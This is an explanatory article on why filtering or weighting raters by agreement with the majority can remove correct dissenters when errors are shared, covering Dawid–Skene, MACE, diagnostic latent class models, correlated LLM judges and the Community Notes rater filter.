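$$FA = q_1 q_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)}\,\sqrt{q_2(1-q_2)}$$

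The overlap between two raters' errors is the sum of the overlap that independent errors would produce and the extra overlap from shared errors. This holds for any two raters answering yes/no questions. In the worked example, two typical raters are each wrong on 22% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4.8% of items, but their errors have a correlation of 0.67, so both are wrong on 16.4%. In practice, when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models in pairs, up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, even after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes.

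High agreement shows only that accuracy could be high. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the raters' mean accuracy is at most the square root of their average pairwise agreement, counting each rater as agreeing perfectly with themselves. This holds if one rater's being right never makes another less likely to be right. The worked example meets that condition, and the limit is 91% for the full pool and 94% after the removals. Raters who often disagree can't all be very accurate, so low agreement is a warning. But a rise in agreement only raises the limit, and in this example mean accuracy falls from 83% to 78% after the removals.

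### What happens to the labels

The filter's effect on the final labels depends on how many people vote on each item. The majority gets the 200 misleading items wrong whether all 100 raters vote or only the 70 who remain after filtering, so the filter changes none of those labels.

The removals did, however, eliminate most of the disagreement that had signalled a problem with the misleading items. In the full pool, misleading items split about 34 to 66, while ordinary items split about 95 to 5. Suppose an expert reviews every item on which more than 20% of raters dissent. Before the removals, the expert would see practically all 200 misleading items and no ordinary ones. Afterwards, the typical misleading item splits 7 to 63, and the expert would see fewer than one of the 200 on average.

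Few projects can pay 100 people to answer every item, though. Suppose the project uses the first 1,000 items to screen its raters and then gives each later item, from the same mix, to a random panel of three. On misleading items, raters in the full pool are right 34% of the time on average. A panel's majority is right if at least two of its three members are, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.34^2 \times 0.66 + 0.34^3 \approx 0.27$$

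After the removals, the average is 10%, and the same formula gives about 0.03. In the next 1,000 items, the number of misleading items labeled correctly falls from about 53 to about 6. Panels label just over 99% of ordinary items correctly both before and after the removals, so overall accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. If the project had kept the careful raters and dismissed the typical ones, overall accuracy would have reached 99%.

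Removing raters also makes disagreement a much weaker warning in small panels. Panels of three disagree on 68% of misleading items before the removals and 27% afterwards. They disagree on 14% of ordinary items in both cases, so a split vote is still some evidence that an item is misleading.

### The condition for reversal

The numbers in the example are convenient, so it is worth asking how special they are. Let $t$ be the share of items that are misleading. Let $g$ be the gap between careful and typical raters on those items, meaning the careful raters' accuracy minus the typical raters'. Let $e$ be the careful raters' advantage on ordinary items. Their overall advantage in accuracy is

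$$(1-t)\,e + t\,g$$

If the majority is right on ordinary items and wrong on misleading ones, a better answer raises a rater's agreement score on an ordinary item and lowers it on a misleading one. The careful raters' advantage in agreement with the majority is therefore

$$(1-t)\,e - t\,g$$

They are more accurate but score lower whenever

$$t\,g > (1-t)\,e$$

In the worked example, $t$ is 0.2, $g$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0, so the left side is 0.16 and the right side is zero. If the careful raters made no errors on the ordinary items, they would have an advantage of 0.05 there, which would raise the right side to 0.04. They would then score 82%, still below the threshold.

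Solving for $t$ shows that the ranking reverses when the share of misleading items is above $e/(e+g)$. If $e$ is 0.05, that threshold is about 6% when $g$ is 0.8, 11% when $g$ is 0.4, and 20% when $g$ is 0.2. A small share is enough because raters who are good enough to keep their jobs usually do about equally well on ordinary items. Most of the difference between a good rater and an excellent one is on the difficult items, and some of those are misleading.

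A lower score doesn't always lead to removal. When the two groups do equally well on ordinary items, a careful rater's score is $0.95 - 0.85t$, where $t$ is the share of misleading items. This drops below the 0.85 cutoff only when $t$ exceeds about 12%. But a project that always dismisses its thirty lowest scorers will remove the careful raters as soon as their scores are reliably lower, even slightly.

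Scoring by average agreement with individual colleagues, as Kurvers and colleagues do, is gentler than comparing each rater with the majority. A careful rater who rejects the flawed code loses a match with most colleagues but gains one with most of the other careful raters. If $m_O$ and $m_M$ are the pool's average accuracy on ordinary and misleading items, the condition becomes

$$t\,g\,(1-2m_M) > (1-t)\,e\,(2m_O-1)$$

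In the worked example, careful raters agree with their colleagues 80% of the time on average, and typical raters 85%. This score still wrongly ranks careful raters below typical ones, but the gap is 5 points instead of 16. If careful raters made no errors on ordinary items, about 15% of items would have to be misleading for this score to reverse the ranking, compared with 6% for agreement with the majority.

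Both conditions also depend on who else is in the pool. If 60 of the 100 raters were careful, about 58 would be right on each of these 200 items, so the majority answer would be correct. The careful raters would score 94% and the typical ones 78%, and the same threshold would remove the less accurate raters, though no one's ability had changed. An item is misleading only relative to the people who answer it, so a filter that improves a pool of specialists can harm a pool of generalists doing the same work.

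### When diligence doesn't help

A serious objection to the example is that careful raters may not be better on misleading items. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) use a simple model in which a person looks at several cues in a case and chooses the answer that most of them favor. In a misleading case, which they call "wicked", most of the cues favor the wrong answer, so looking at more of them makes the person less likely to be right. If each cue favors the right answer with probability 0.4, someone who looks at three cues is right 35% of the time and someone who looks at nine is right 27% of the time.

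In that model the gap $g$ is negative for the more diligent rater, which rules out the reversal in the worked example but allows a different one. Suppose that 20% of items are misleading, and that diligent raters are 5 points more accurate than hasty ones on ordinary items but 30 points less accurate on misleading ones. Overall, the diligent raters' accuracy is 2 points lower, but their agreement with the majority is 10 points higher. In general, agreement with the majority ranks two groups wrongly whenever $t|g|$ is larger than $(1-t)|e|$, whichever group is more accurate on misleading items.

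The thirty careful raters must therefore be patient and also know or notice something that changes what the evidence means, as the security specialist does with the path check. If no one in the pool has such knowledge, the only correct dissenters that filtering can remove are people who guessed well.

### Why the proof doesn't rule this out

Mean accuracy in the worked example is 83%, above the 50% that Kurvers and colleagues require. Their formula predicts that a careful rater will have an average agreement of 79% with other raters and a typical rater 68%, but the actual figures are 80% and 85%. The ranking reverses because agreement is 17 percentage points higher than predicted for typical raters and only one point higher for careful raters.

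Those extra points come from shared errors. Without the assumption of independence, the expected agreement between two raters is

$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) + 2\,\text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ is right on an item and 0 otherwise. The covariance is positive when two raters tend to be right on the same items and wrong on the same items. For two typical raters, the last term adds 23 points of agreement. It adds about 1 point for a mixed pair and almost nothing for two careful raters, who make few mistakes and rarely the same ones.

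The raters in the example answer any given item independently, without copying one another. The covariance arises because a typical rater's accuracy is 95% on one type of item and 10% on another, whereas the proof assumes that each rater has a single probability of being right on any item. The typical rater's average accuracy of 78% hides this difference. The requirement that raters be right more than half the time has to hold on the items that distinguish raters, and in this example it fails on all of them.

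The simulations don't cover the example either, although they include strongly dependent answers. They tie every person to the same opinion leader with the same strength, so no group of weaker raters has its own shared mistake. In the worked example, the correlation between errors is 0.67 for two typical raters, 0.07 for a mixed pair and 0.01 for two careful raters. Kurvers and colleagues warn that the link between agreement and accuracy can break down when correlations differ between groups of people or types of case, even if average accuracy is above 0.5. They found no evidence of such differences in their four datasets. But within individual cases, agreement was associated with accuracy only where the majority was right, and they say that their method fails to select the people who solve the "wicked" cases, where the majority is wrong.

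Meir and colleagues have a more general formula that makes the problem visible. They measure each worker's average distance from the others, which for yes/no items is the share of items on which they disagree. The expected distance is

$$E[\pi_i] = f_i + \mu - 2\,\langle b_i, b_{\mathcal T}\rangle$$

Here $f_i$ is the worker's own error, $\mu$ is the average error in the pool, and the last term measures how far the worker's systematic errors overlap with everyone else's. If the pool has no systematic errors, that term is zero and distance from the others is a perfect guide to error. The worked example gives these values:

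| | Own error | Average error | Subtracted for overlap | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Careful rater | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A typical rater's errors overlap so much with the pool's that the deduction is larger than the errors. Without assumptions about how people err, the formula guarantees very little. Meir and colleagues prove that a rater with more than nine times the average error is always farther from the others than a rater with less than the average error, and that this does not hold for any smaller multiple. In the worked example, the guarantee covers no raters because nine times the average error is more than 100%, the highest possible error rate.

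With just two types of worker, it is possible to say how many bad ones a pool can tolerate. An earlier version of the paper, Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, covers the case in which the good workers have no systematic error. Their scores are better as long as the share of bad workers is below

$$\frac{f_{\text{bad}} - f_{\text{good}}}{2\,\lVert b_{\text{bad}}\rVert^2}$$

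where the denominator is twice the squared size of the bad workers' systematic error. If the careful raters in the example never made a mistake, the limit would be 67%. The pool has 70% typical raters, so even perfect careful raters would score slightly worse than the people who share the error.

### How often errors are independent

The case for filtering by agreement therefore depends on how people err. Litvinova and colleagues think it unrealistic that most cases in a field would be wicked, since experts would then do worse than chance. That seems right, but in the calculations above, a share of 6% or 20% was enough to reverse the ranking. They report that a "considerable subset" of cases was wicked in two sets of medical images, although the experts beat chance in both. One was the set of spine X-rays on which majorities did so well. The other came from the same study of radiologists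 as the table's mammograms, for which agreement was the weakest guide to accuracy among the four tasks. More wicked cases could explain the weaker correlation, but nobody has tested that.

Language models now do some of the same rating work, and researchers have measured their shared errors in detail. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

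$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models that compared pairs of responses, where a correlation of only 0.21 reduced the panel to the equivalent of 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, the 100 raters in the worked example are equivalent to about 2.7 independent raters, and the 70 who remain after filtering are equivalent to about 1.5.

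Correlated errors don't by themselves show that filtering would do harm. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 models in a panel disagreed with the human reference answer on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third, far more items than independent errors would produce. It notes that differences in item difficulty can produce such clusters. For a filter, the cause matters less than whether any rater dissents correctly. On an item that every rater gets wrong, everyone matches the majority and no one's agreement score drops. The ranking goes wrong only when some raters are right on items that most get wrong.

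More answer options can make agreement more reliable, because people who are wrong may choose different wrong answers. Meir and colleagues extend the formula for independent errors to multiple-choice questions. If $\theta$ is the probability that two workers who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, agreement ranks workers correctly as long as the average error rate is below $1/(1+\theta)$. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly, $\theta$ is 1/3 and the limit is 75%, compared with 50% for yes/no questions. But if everyone who is wrong chooses the same option, $\theta$ is 1 and the limit is still 50%.

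Wrong answers are often spread unevenly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 language models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

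Kim and colleagues also used one of the models as a judge and scored the others against its answers, much as a project might score raters against a single reviewer. As with wrong gold answers, the judge's mistakes distorted the scores, which were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for models more accurate than it.

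## How repeated weighting by statistical models strengthens a shared error

Statistical models that weight raters instead of removing them, such as Dawid–Skene and MACE, estimate the raters' accuracy and the correct answers together from the raters' answers alone. They can find a few experts among many raters who are guessing. But when most raters share an error, the models give the most weight to the raters who made it.

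### Dawid–Skene

The best-known of these models dates from 1979 and carries the names of Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe several versions. In the most general one, each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each possible true answer. In the simplest, each rater has a single accuracy that applies to every item. For yes/no questions, the simple version works like this:

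1. Label each item with the majority's answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the current labels.
3. Turn each estimate into a weight, and use the weighted votes to work out how likely each answer is to be correct.
4. Return to step 2 with the new labels, and stop when they no longer change.

After the first round the labels are probabilities. If an item is 70% likely to be a yes, a rater who said yes gets 0.7 of a match and a rater who said no gets 0.3. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, give formulas that amount to

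$$p_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left[x_{ij}\,y_j + (1-x_{ij})(1-y_j)\right]$$

$$\ln\frac{y_j}{1-y_j} = \sum_i (2x_{ij}-1)\,w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if rater $i$ answered yes to item $j$ and 0 if they answered no, $y_j$ is the current probability that yes is correct, and $m$ is the number of items. Each yes adds the rater's weight $w_i$ to the total and each no subtracts it. An estimated accuracy of 95% gives a weight of 2.94, 80% gives 1.39, and 50% gives zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a yes from that rater counts as evidence for no.

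The estimate in step 2 is an agreement score. In the ten-answer example, the three generalists match the majority every time, so the first estimate of their accuracy is 100%. The formula then gives them infinite weight, and the specialist could never outvote them. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimate a little away from 0 and 1, because an estimate that reaches either extreme stays there. This makes the generalists' weights finite, but the specialist's weight is still smaller than theirs.

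### MACE

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a model aimed at spammers. Its name stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. For each item, the model assumes that rater $j$ either tries, and then always gives the correct answer, or spams, and then picks an answer by habit without regard to the item. The probability of trying is the competence parameter $\theta_j$. If the true answer is $t$, the rater gives answer $a$ with probability

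$$\theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[a=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

where the first term applies only if $a$ is the true answer, and $\xi_j(a)$ is how often the rater picks $a$ when spamming. Someone who always clicks the first option has $\xi_j = 1$ for that option.

The model assumes that a rater who tries always answers correctly. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and chose it to keep the model simple. Any answer the model labels wrong therefore counts as evidence of spamming, including a correct answer from a dissenter who studied the item longer than anyone else.

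The program fits the model in 50 rounds from a random start, does this 100 times, and keeps the run that makes the observed answers most probable. MACE doesn't remove any raters. Hovy and colleagues criticize removal by agreement because it has no natural stopping point before one rater remains. But they also suggest using $\theta$ to invite trustworthy raters to future tasks and block untrustworthy ones. On three datasets, $\theta$ tracked raters' measured accuracy well. A project that blocks raters with a low $\theta$ is still filtering by agreement, because MACE estimates $\theta$ from the same votes.

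### The assumption behind both models

Both models assume *conditional independence*: once the true answer is known, one rater's answer carries no further information about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of Dawid–Skene. For $M$ raters, it means that

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_M \mid y) = \prod_{i=1}^{M}\Pr(x_i \mid y)$$

The model assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it can add up the weights as though each vote were a separate piece of evidence. The typical raters in the worked example violate this assumption badly, since their errors have a correlation of 0.67.

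### When the models rescue a minority

Suppose 100 raters answer 1,000 yes/no items. Five are experts who are always right, and the other 95 flip coins. The majority is right on about 70% of items. The experts match it on those items, and each guesser matches it on about 54%, which is above half because the guesser's own vote is part of the count. The first weights are therefore about 0.82 for an expert and 0.14 for a guesser. The weighted vote is right on more than 99% of items. In the next round, the experts' weights rise steeply and the guessers' fall to nearly zero.

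Gao and Zhou prove this kind of result for large crowds of perfect experts and random guessers. Majority voting works only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the number of raters. With 100 experts among 10,000 raters, for instance, the majority is wrong on about 16% of items. With 20 experts, it is wrong on about 42%, which is close to guessing. Dawid–Skene's error rate falls exponentially as the number of experts grows, even when their share of the crowd approaches zero. The proof requires far more items than raters. It also requires raters to be better than chance on average, because otherwise the model can't distinguish the right labels from their exact opposite.

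The model can recover the answers of an expert minority if everyone else's mistakes share no pattern, because the experts are then the only raters who consistently agree with each other. In the worked example, however, the typical raters are as consistent as the careful ones and outnumber them. Two raters from the same group agree on 88.8% of items, whether they are typical or careful.

Simulations often assume that raters err independently, which favors statistical models such as Dawid–Skene. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated 12 raters: five experts, five mediocre raters and two who were usually wrong. Dawid–Skene recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. Because the simulated raters erred independently, the result supports using the model when errors are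 independent but doesn't show how it performs when raters share an error.

### The worked example, continued

In the worked example, the majority labels are wrong on the 200 misleading items. When Dawid–Skene starts from those labels, its first estimates of accuracy are the agreement scores, 94% for typical raters and 78% for careful ones. The first weights are

$$\text{typical: } \ln\frac{0.94}{0.06} = 2.75 \qquad \text{careful: } \ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} = 1.27$$

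| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Dawid–Skene weight | MACE's $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| Careful rater | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.56 |

The last column is calculated from the same estimates, assuming that a spamming rater picks yes and no equally often. Under that assumption, $\theta$ is twice the accuracy minus one. By this measure, the careful raters ignore 44% of the items.

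On a misleading item, the 7 typical and 27 careful raters who are right have 34% of the unweighted vote but only 23% of the weighted vote. The labels don't change, so the procedure stops. Because the formula treats the 66 votes for the wrong answer as independent evidence, it puts the odds in favor of that answer at more than 10<sup>53</sup> to 1.

A project that sends items to an expert whenever the model is less than 99% sure would send none of the 200. Ranking items by certainty would work better, because the odds on a typical ordinary item are even higher, about 10<sup>90</sup> to 1. MACE lets users leave out the items it is least certain about, and in this example leaving out the least certain fifth would remove the misleading ones.

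It would be natural to blame the starting point. But suppose the program somehow started from the correct label for every item. Its first estimates would then be the true accuracies, and the weights would swap, giving careful raters 2.75 and typical ones 1.27. On an average misleading item, the careful raters have a surplus of 24 votes for the right answer and the typical raters a surplus of 56 for the wrong one:

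$$24 \times 2.75 = 66 \qquad 56 \times 1.27 = 71$$

The wrong answer still wins on most of the misleading items, though votes vary from item to item and the right answer would win on about 36% of them. The new labels give estimated accuracies of about 89% for typical raters and 84% for careful ones, and the next vote, weighted by these estimates, gets practically all 200 items wrong. The model moves away from the correct labels because the wrong ones fit the answers better. The answers of 70 people match the wrong labels 94% of the time but the right ones only 78%. Running the program from many random starts and keeping the best fit, as MACE does, would favor the wrong labels for the same reason.

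The model goes wrong because it gives each rater a single weight, which can't reflect skill on one kind of item. If it had separate weights for misleading items, they would be −2.20 for typical raters and 2.20 for careful ones, and the model would choose the right answer by a wide margin. But this would require knowing which items were misleading.

A confusion matrix doesn't supply that knowledge. Suppose all 200 misleading items are flawed code that looks correct, and the ordinary items are half correct and half flawed. Starting from the majority's labels, the model estimates that careful raters approve only 67% of correct code, compared with 93% for typical raters. The model therefore counts their detection of hidden flaws as a tendency to reject correct code, and the misleading items stay mislabeled.

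Gao and Zhou describe a related failure in which the majority is right. Half of the raters are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half guess on common items and are 80% accurate on rare ones. The common items dominate the estimates, so the model gives most of the weight to raters who guess on the rare items. The model has at least a 30% chance of an error as large as getting an eighth of the rare items wrong, however many raters there are. Majority voting does much better because random guesses cancel out and the specialists in each kind of item decide the vote. The security specialist from the ten-answer example would lose influence in such a model even if nobody else shared an error.

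A cruder weighting rule can do less harm. Beskorovainyi describes one from a system that sorts shop products into categories. Each rater's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 for each answer that matches the weighted majority and falls by 0.1 for each that doesn't, but stays between 0 and 2. The weight of anyone who agrees more often than not gradually rises to 2. Beskorovainyi considers this a flaw because the rule then barely distinguishes experts from mediocre raters. In the worked example, the rule would protect the careful raters, whose 78% agreement would keep their weights near 2, but the majority would still get the misleading items wrong. A trained classifier can also vote once it passes a quality check, and Beskorovainyi warns that it may then reinforce its own errors.

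*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested Dawid–Skene on panels of language models whose errors were correlated. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid–Skene got 70.7% of items right, which was worse than a plain majority vote. It helped somewhat on another dataset. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every method of combining the judges' answers.

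### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers use the same mathematics, in *latent class models*, to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Patients correspond to items, tests to raters, and whether a patient is infected to the unknown true answer. The models use the pattern of results across several tests to estimate each test's *sensitivity* (the share of infected people it detects) and *specificity* (the share of uninfected people it correctly clears). Many assume conditional independence, which fails if some infections are harder to detect than others or if several tests measure the same thing.

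Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated groups of 500 people who each took five tests. Four were blood tests whose results depended on each other. The fifth was a culture test, which tries to grow the bacterium from a sample. Its errors were independent of the blood tests' errors, and its specificity of 99% was the highest of the five.

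When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people and the model assumed independent errors, it underestimated the culture test's specificity. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations, or 12.5% when the blood tests also shared errors on uninfected people. A likely reason is that when the culture test finds an infection that all four blood tests miss, the model counts this correct dissent as a false alarm.

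The model did worse when it assumed that the culture test was always correct, and its intervals for the blood tests' specificity never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect reference test as perfect. The same probably holds for a rating project choosing between a statistical model and one reviewer treated as infallible.

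A model that wrongly assumes tests err independently can overestimate the accuracy of tests that share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which were correlated in people with the disease, across 504 combinations of sample size, disease frequency, accuracy and correlation, with 1,000 datasets for each. A model that assumed independence overestimated the correlated tests' sensitivity by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst cases. Its intervals contained the true sensitivity only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients this fell to about 5%, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

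### Finding the dependence

The usual checks of model fit compare the agreement that the model predicts between each pair of tests with the agreement in the data. In Okkaoglu and colleagues' simulations, these checks detected a problem with the model in 65% to 74% of datasets. But they identified the correlated pair in only 10% to 12%, and wrongly pointed to the two independent tests in 50% to 65%.

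In one example, all four tests were equally accurate, and every pair would have agreed 82% of the time without the correlation. The correlation raised agreement between the first two tests to 87%. The model adjusted its estimates to match this highest figure, so it predicted 86% agreement for the correlated tests but only 79% for the two independent tests, which actually agreed 82% of the time. The gap between predicted and observed agreement was therefore larger for the independent tests than for the correlated ones. The checks worked properly in a few settings where the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones and so agreed with each other most, but the estimates were already unbiased in those settings.

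In the worked example, if the project takes the majority's labels as correct, two careful raters' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.67, because both reject the majority's answer on the misleading items. The correlation for two typical raters is about 0.01. When errors are measured against the correct labels instead, the correlation is about 0.01 for the careful raters and 0.67 for the typical ones. A project that uses the majority's labels to look for raters who copy one another would therefore suspect the careful ones.

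### Models that allow for dependence

Some models allow for dependent errors from the start. Keddie and colleagues gave each infected person an unobserved score for how easy the infection was to detect, which affected all four blood tests. In the simulations where the blood tests shared errors on infected people, this raised the share of intervals containing the culture test's true specificity from 8.3% to 96.9%. It barely reduced precision when the tests were independent. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists.

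They also reanalyzed test results from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Sixty-nine patients were positive on all five tests. The independence model predicted 49, and a model that allowed the blood tests to depend on each other in both infected and uninfected people predicted 65. Switching to the second model lowered the estimated specificity of one blood test from 87% to 76%.

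To estimate the extra quantities, these models need enough independent numbers from the data. Four yes/no tests can produce 16 patterns of results, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide 15 independent numbers. The independence model has nine unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, and the share of people who are infected. A separate dependence for each of the six pairs of tests, in both infected and uninfected people, adds 12 more. The 15 numbers cannot determine all 21 unknowns, however many people are tested. With three tests, the data provide only seven independent numbers, and the independence model alone has seven unknowns. A fixed panel of three raters is therefore too small to estimate dependence without other information.

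It is most useful to know which tests depend on each other. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that models with the right pairs specified in advance were much less biased than the independence model, though some bias remained with 2,000 patients in the more complex settings. They also tried including every pair and shrinking weak dependencies toward zero. In the hardest setting, where four of five tests depended on each other in both infected and uninfected people, 22% of these models failed to converge. With 2,000 patients, those that did converge identified only 13% to 15% of the real dependencies.

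*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models used as judges. An Ising model has a term for each pair of judges that can raise their probability of agreeing whatever the true answer is, so their agreement needn't count as independent evidence. However, it is difficult to guess which judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* points out that models can share training data as well as a developer. In the panel of nine, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

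Even a perfect account of the dependence would not show which raters were wrong. In the worked example, the typical raters and the careful raters gave opposite answers on 200 items, and the votes would be the same whichever group was wrong. The project could only find out from outside information, such as verified answers to some of the 200. MACE accepts known answers, but they help slowly because each rater has only one weight. The project would have to supply correct answers for half of all the items, chosen at random, before the careful raters' weight caught up with the typical raters'.

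## Community Notes: a rater filter at large scale

Community Notes is a program on X, formerly Twitter, in which users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes both the code of the program's rater filter and the ratings that go into it. By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had supplied about 184 million ratings (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm.

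### How a note gets published

Raters mark a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X instead shows a note only if enough people "from different points of view" find it helpful. To find such notes, the algorithm fits this model to the ratings:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

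Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, and $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The term $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of the scale.

Suppose a note has a viewpoint score of 0.6, and two raters have scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The model predicts that the first will rate the note 0.3 higher because they share its viewpoint, and that the second will rate it 0.3 lower. If only raters like the first approve of the note, the model can attribute much of their approval to viewpoint. If both kinds approve, it attributes their approval to the note's helpfulness.

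X publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version in which a note with estimated helpfulness below −0.05 gets the status "Not Helpful". The rest stay at "Needs More Ratings", and ordinary users never see them. Truong and colleagues cite a count in which only 8.3% of submitted notes reached "Helpful" status.

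### The filter between the two rounds

The main version of the algorithm fits the model twice. The first fit gives each note a provisional status. The algorithm then scores raters on how often their ratings matched those statuses, discards the ratings of anyone who scored too low, and fits the model again to decide which notes to publish. This amounts to one step of the repeated weighting in Dawid–Skene, with every weight set to zero or one.

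Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a documentation page from 2024, defines the agreement score as

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of the rater's *valid* ratings and $s$ is the number of those that match the note's final status. The penalty term $h$ counts the times the rater marked a note Helpful when raters broadly agreed that it was harassing or abusive. The removal threshold is 0.66. Someone who matches the status on 36 of 40 valid ratings scores 0.90, but a single Helpful rating for an abusive note lowers this to 26/40, or 0.65, and the second round ignores all of that person's ratings.

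A rating is valid only if the rater gave it before they could have known the outcome. X releases its rating data 48 hours after a note appears, so later ratings don't count toward the rater's score. Ratings that arrive after the note first receives a Helpful or Not Helpful status don't count either, although if the note later switches between the two, ratings made before the switch can count. Without these limits, people could raise their scores by going back to old notes and copying the result. The limits also reward fast rating. Notes that never get a status don't affect anyone's score.

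A good rater can fail by chance, as with small batches of gold questions. Someone who matches the final status 80% of the time has about a 26% chance of falling below 0.66 on five valid ratings. The second round also excludes raters who have fewer than ten ratings in total, who have no valid ratings, or whose own notes have done badly.

X has changed the rule since introducing it but has kept its core. The change log in Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) records that X increased the harassment penalty in February 2024 and applied it to more notes. In August 2025, the published Community Notes code still computed the share of a rater's valid ratings that matched the notes' status and removed raters below a minimum. In that version, the penalty starts at 10 and grows with the note's harassment score, and a rater must meet the minimum both with and without the penalty.

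### The case for filtering

X defends the filter mainly as a way to make manipulation harder. Anyone who meets the entry requirements can rate notes, and some people rate them dishonestly. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* (2025) describes efforts by Telegram users to push published notes back to "Needs More Ratings", where the public wouldn't see them. In the documentation, X also argues that the filter gives more influence to people who can tell which notes will seem helpful across different points of view, and calls the scores "a simple first approach". Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* (2022) introduced a related score that new members must raise before they can write notes, with the stated aim of encouraging thoughtful work.

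The design also penalizes dissenters less than the majority-vote filters in the earlier sections. The reference answer is a status that usually requires support from both camps, so a rater in the smaller camp doesn't lose points simply for being outnumbered. If the camps split over a note, it will probably stay at "Needs More Ratings" and not affect any rater's score.

The threshold is also fairly low. In the worked example with 100 raters, a cutoff of 0.66 would keep all thirty careful raters unless more than about 34% of the scored items were misleading.

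But support from both camps doesn't protect against a mistake that both make. Suppose a note misreads a government statistic in a way that most people on either side would miss. A statistician who marks it Not Helpful loses a point when it reaches Helpful status. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a separate safeguard for such notes. Raters can mark a note as incorrect, and if a surprising number of these marks come from people whose objections the model didn't predict, the note has to meet a higher standard or may not appear at all. The filter, by contrast, counts unexpected dissent against the rater.

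According to the same document, X also fits separate models to notes on particular topics, and it runs them without the rater filter because the filter "tends to remove too many ratings" for confident predictions.

### A test with dishonest raters

Nobody knows which real notes are truly helpful, so Truong and colleagues tested X's own code on simulated ratings. They created 20,000 notes, each with a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and 10,750 raters, each with a true leniency and viewpoint. They then generated about 1.84 million ratings, matching the real data on the number of ratings per note and per rater and on the proportions of Helpful, Somewhat Helpful and Not Helpful ratings. This let them check how many of the truly helpful notes the algorithm published.

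Some of the raters were dishonest. They rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. The filter removed nearly all of these raters while they were few. If they reversed their ratings of helpful notes every time, the filter stopped catching them once they made up about 12% of the pool, and the algorithm then published only unhelpful notes. If they did so only about 70% of the time, the same failure occurred at just over 20% of the pool.

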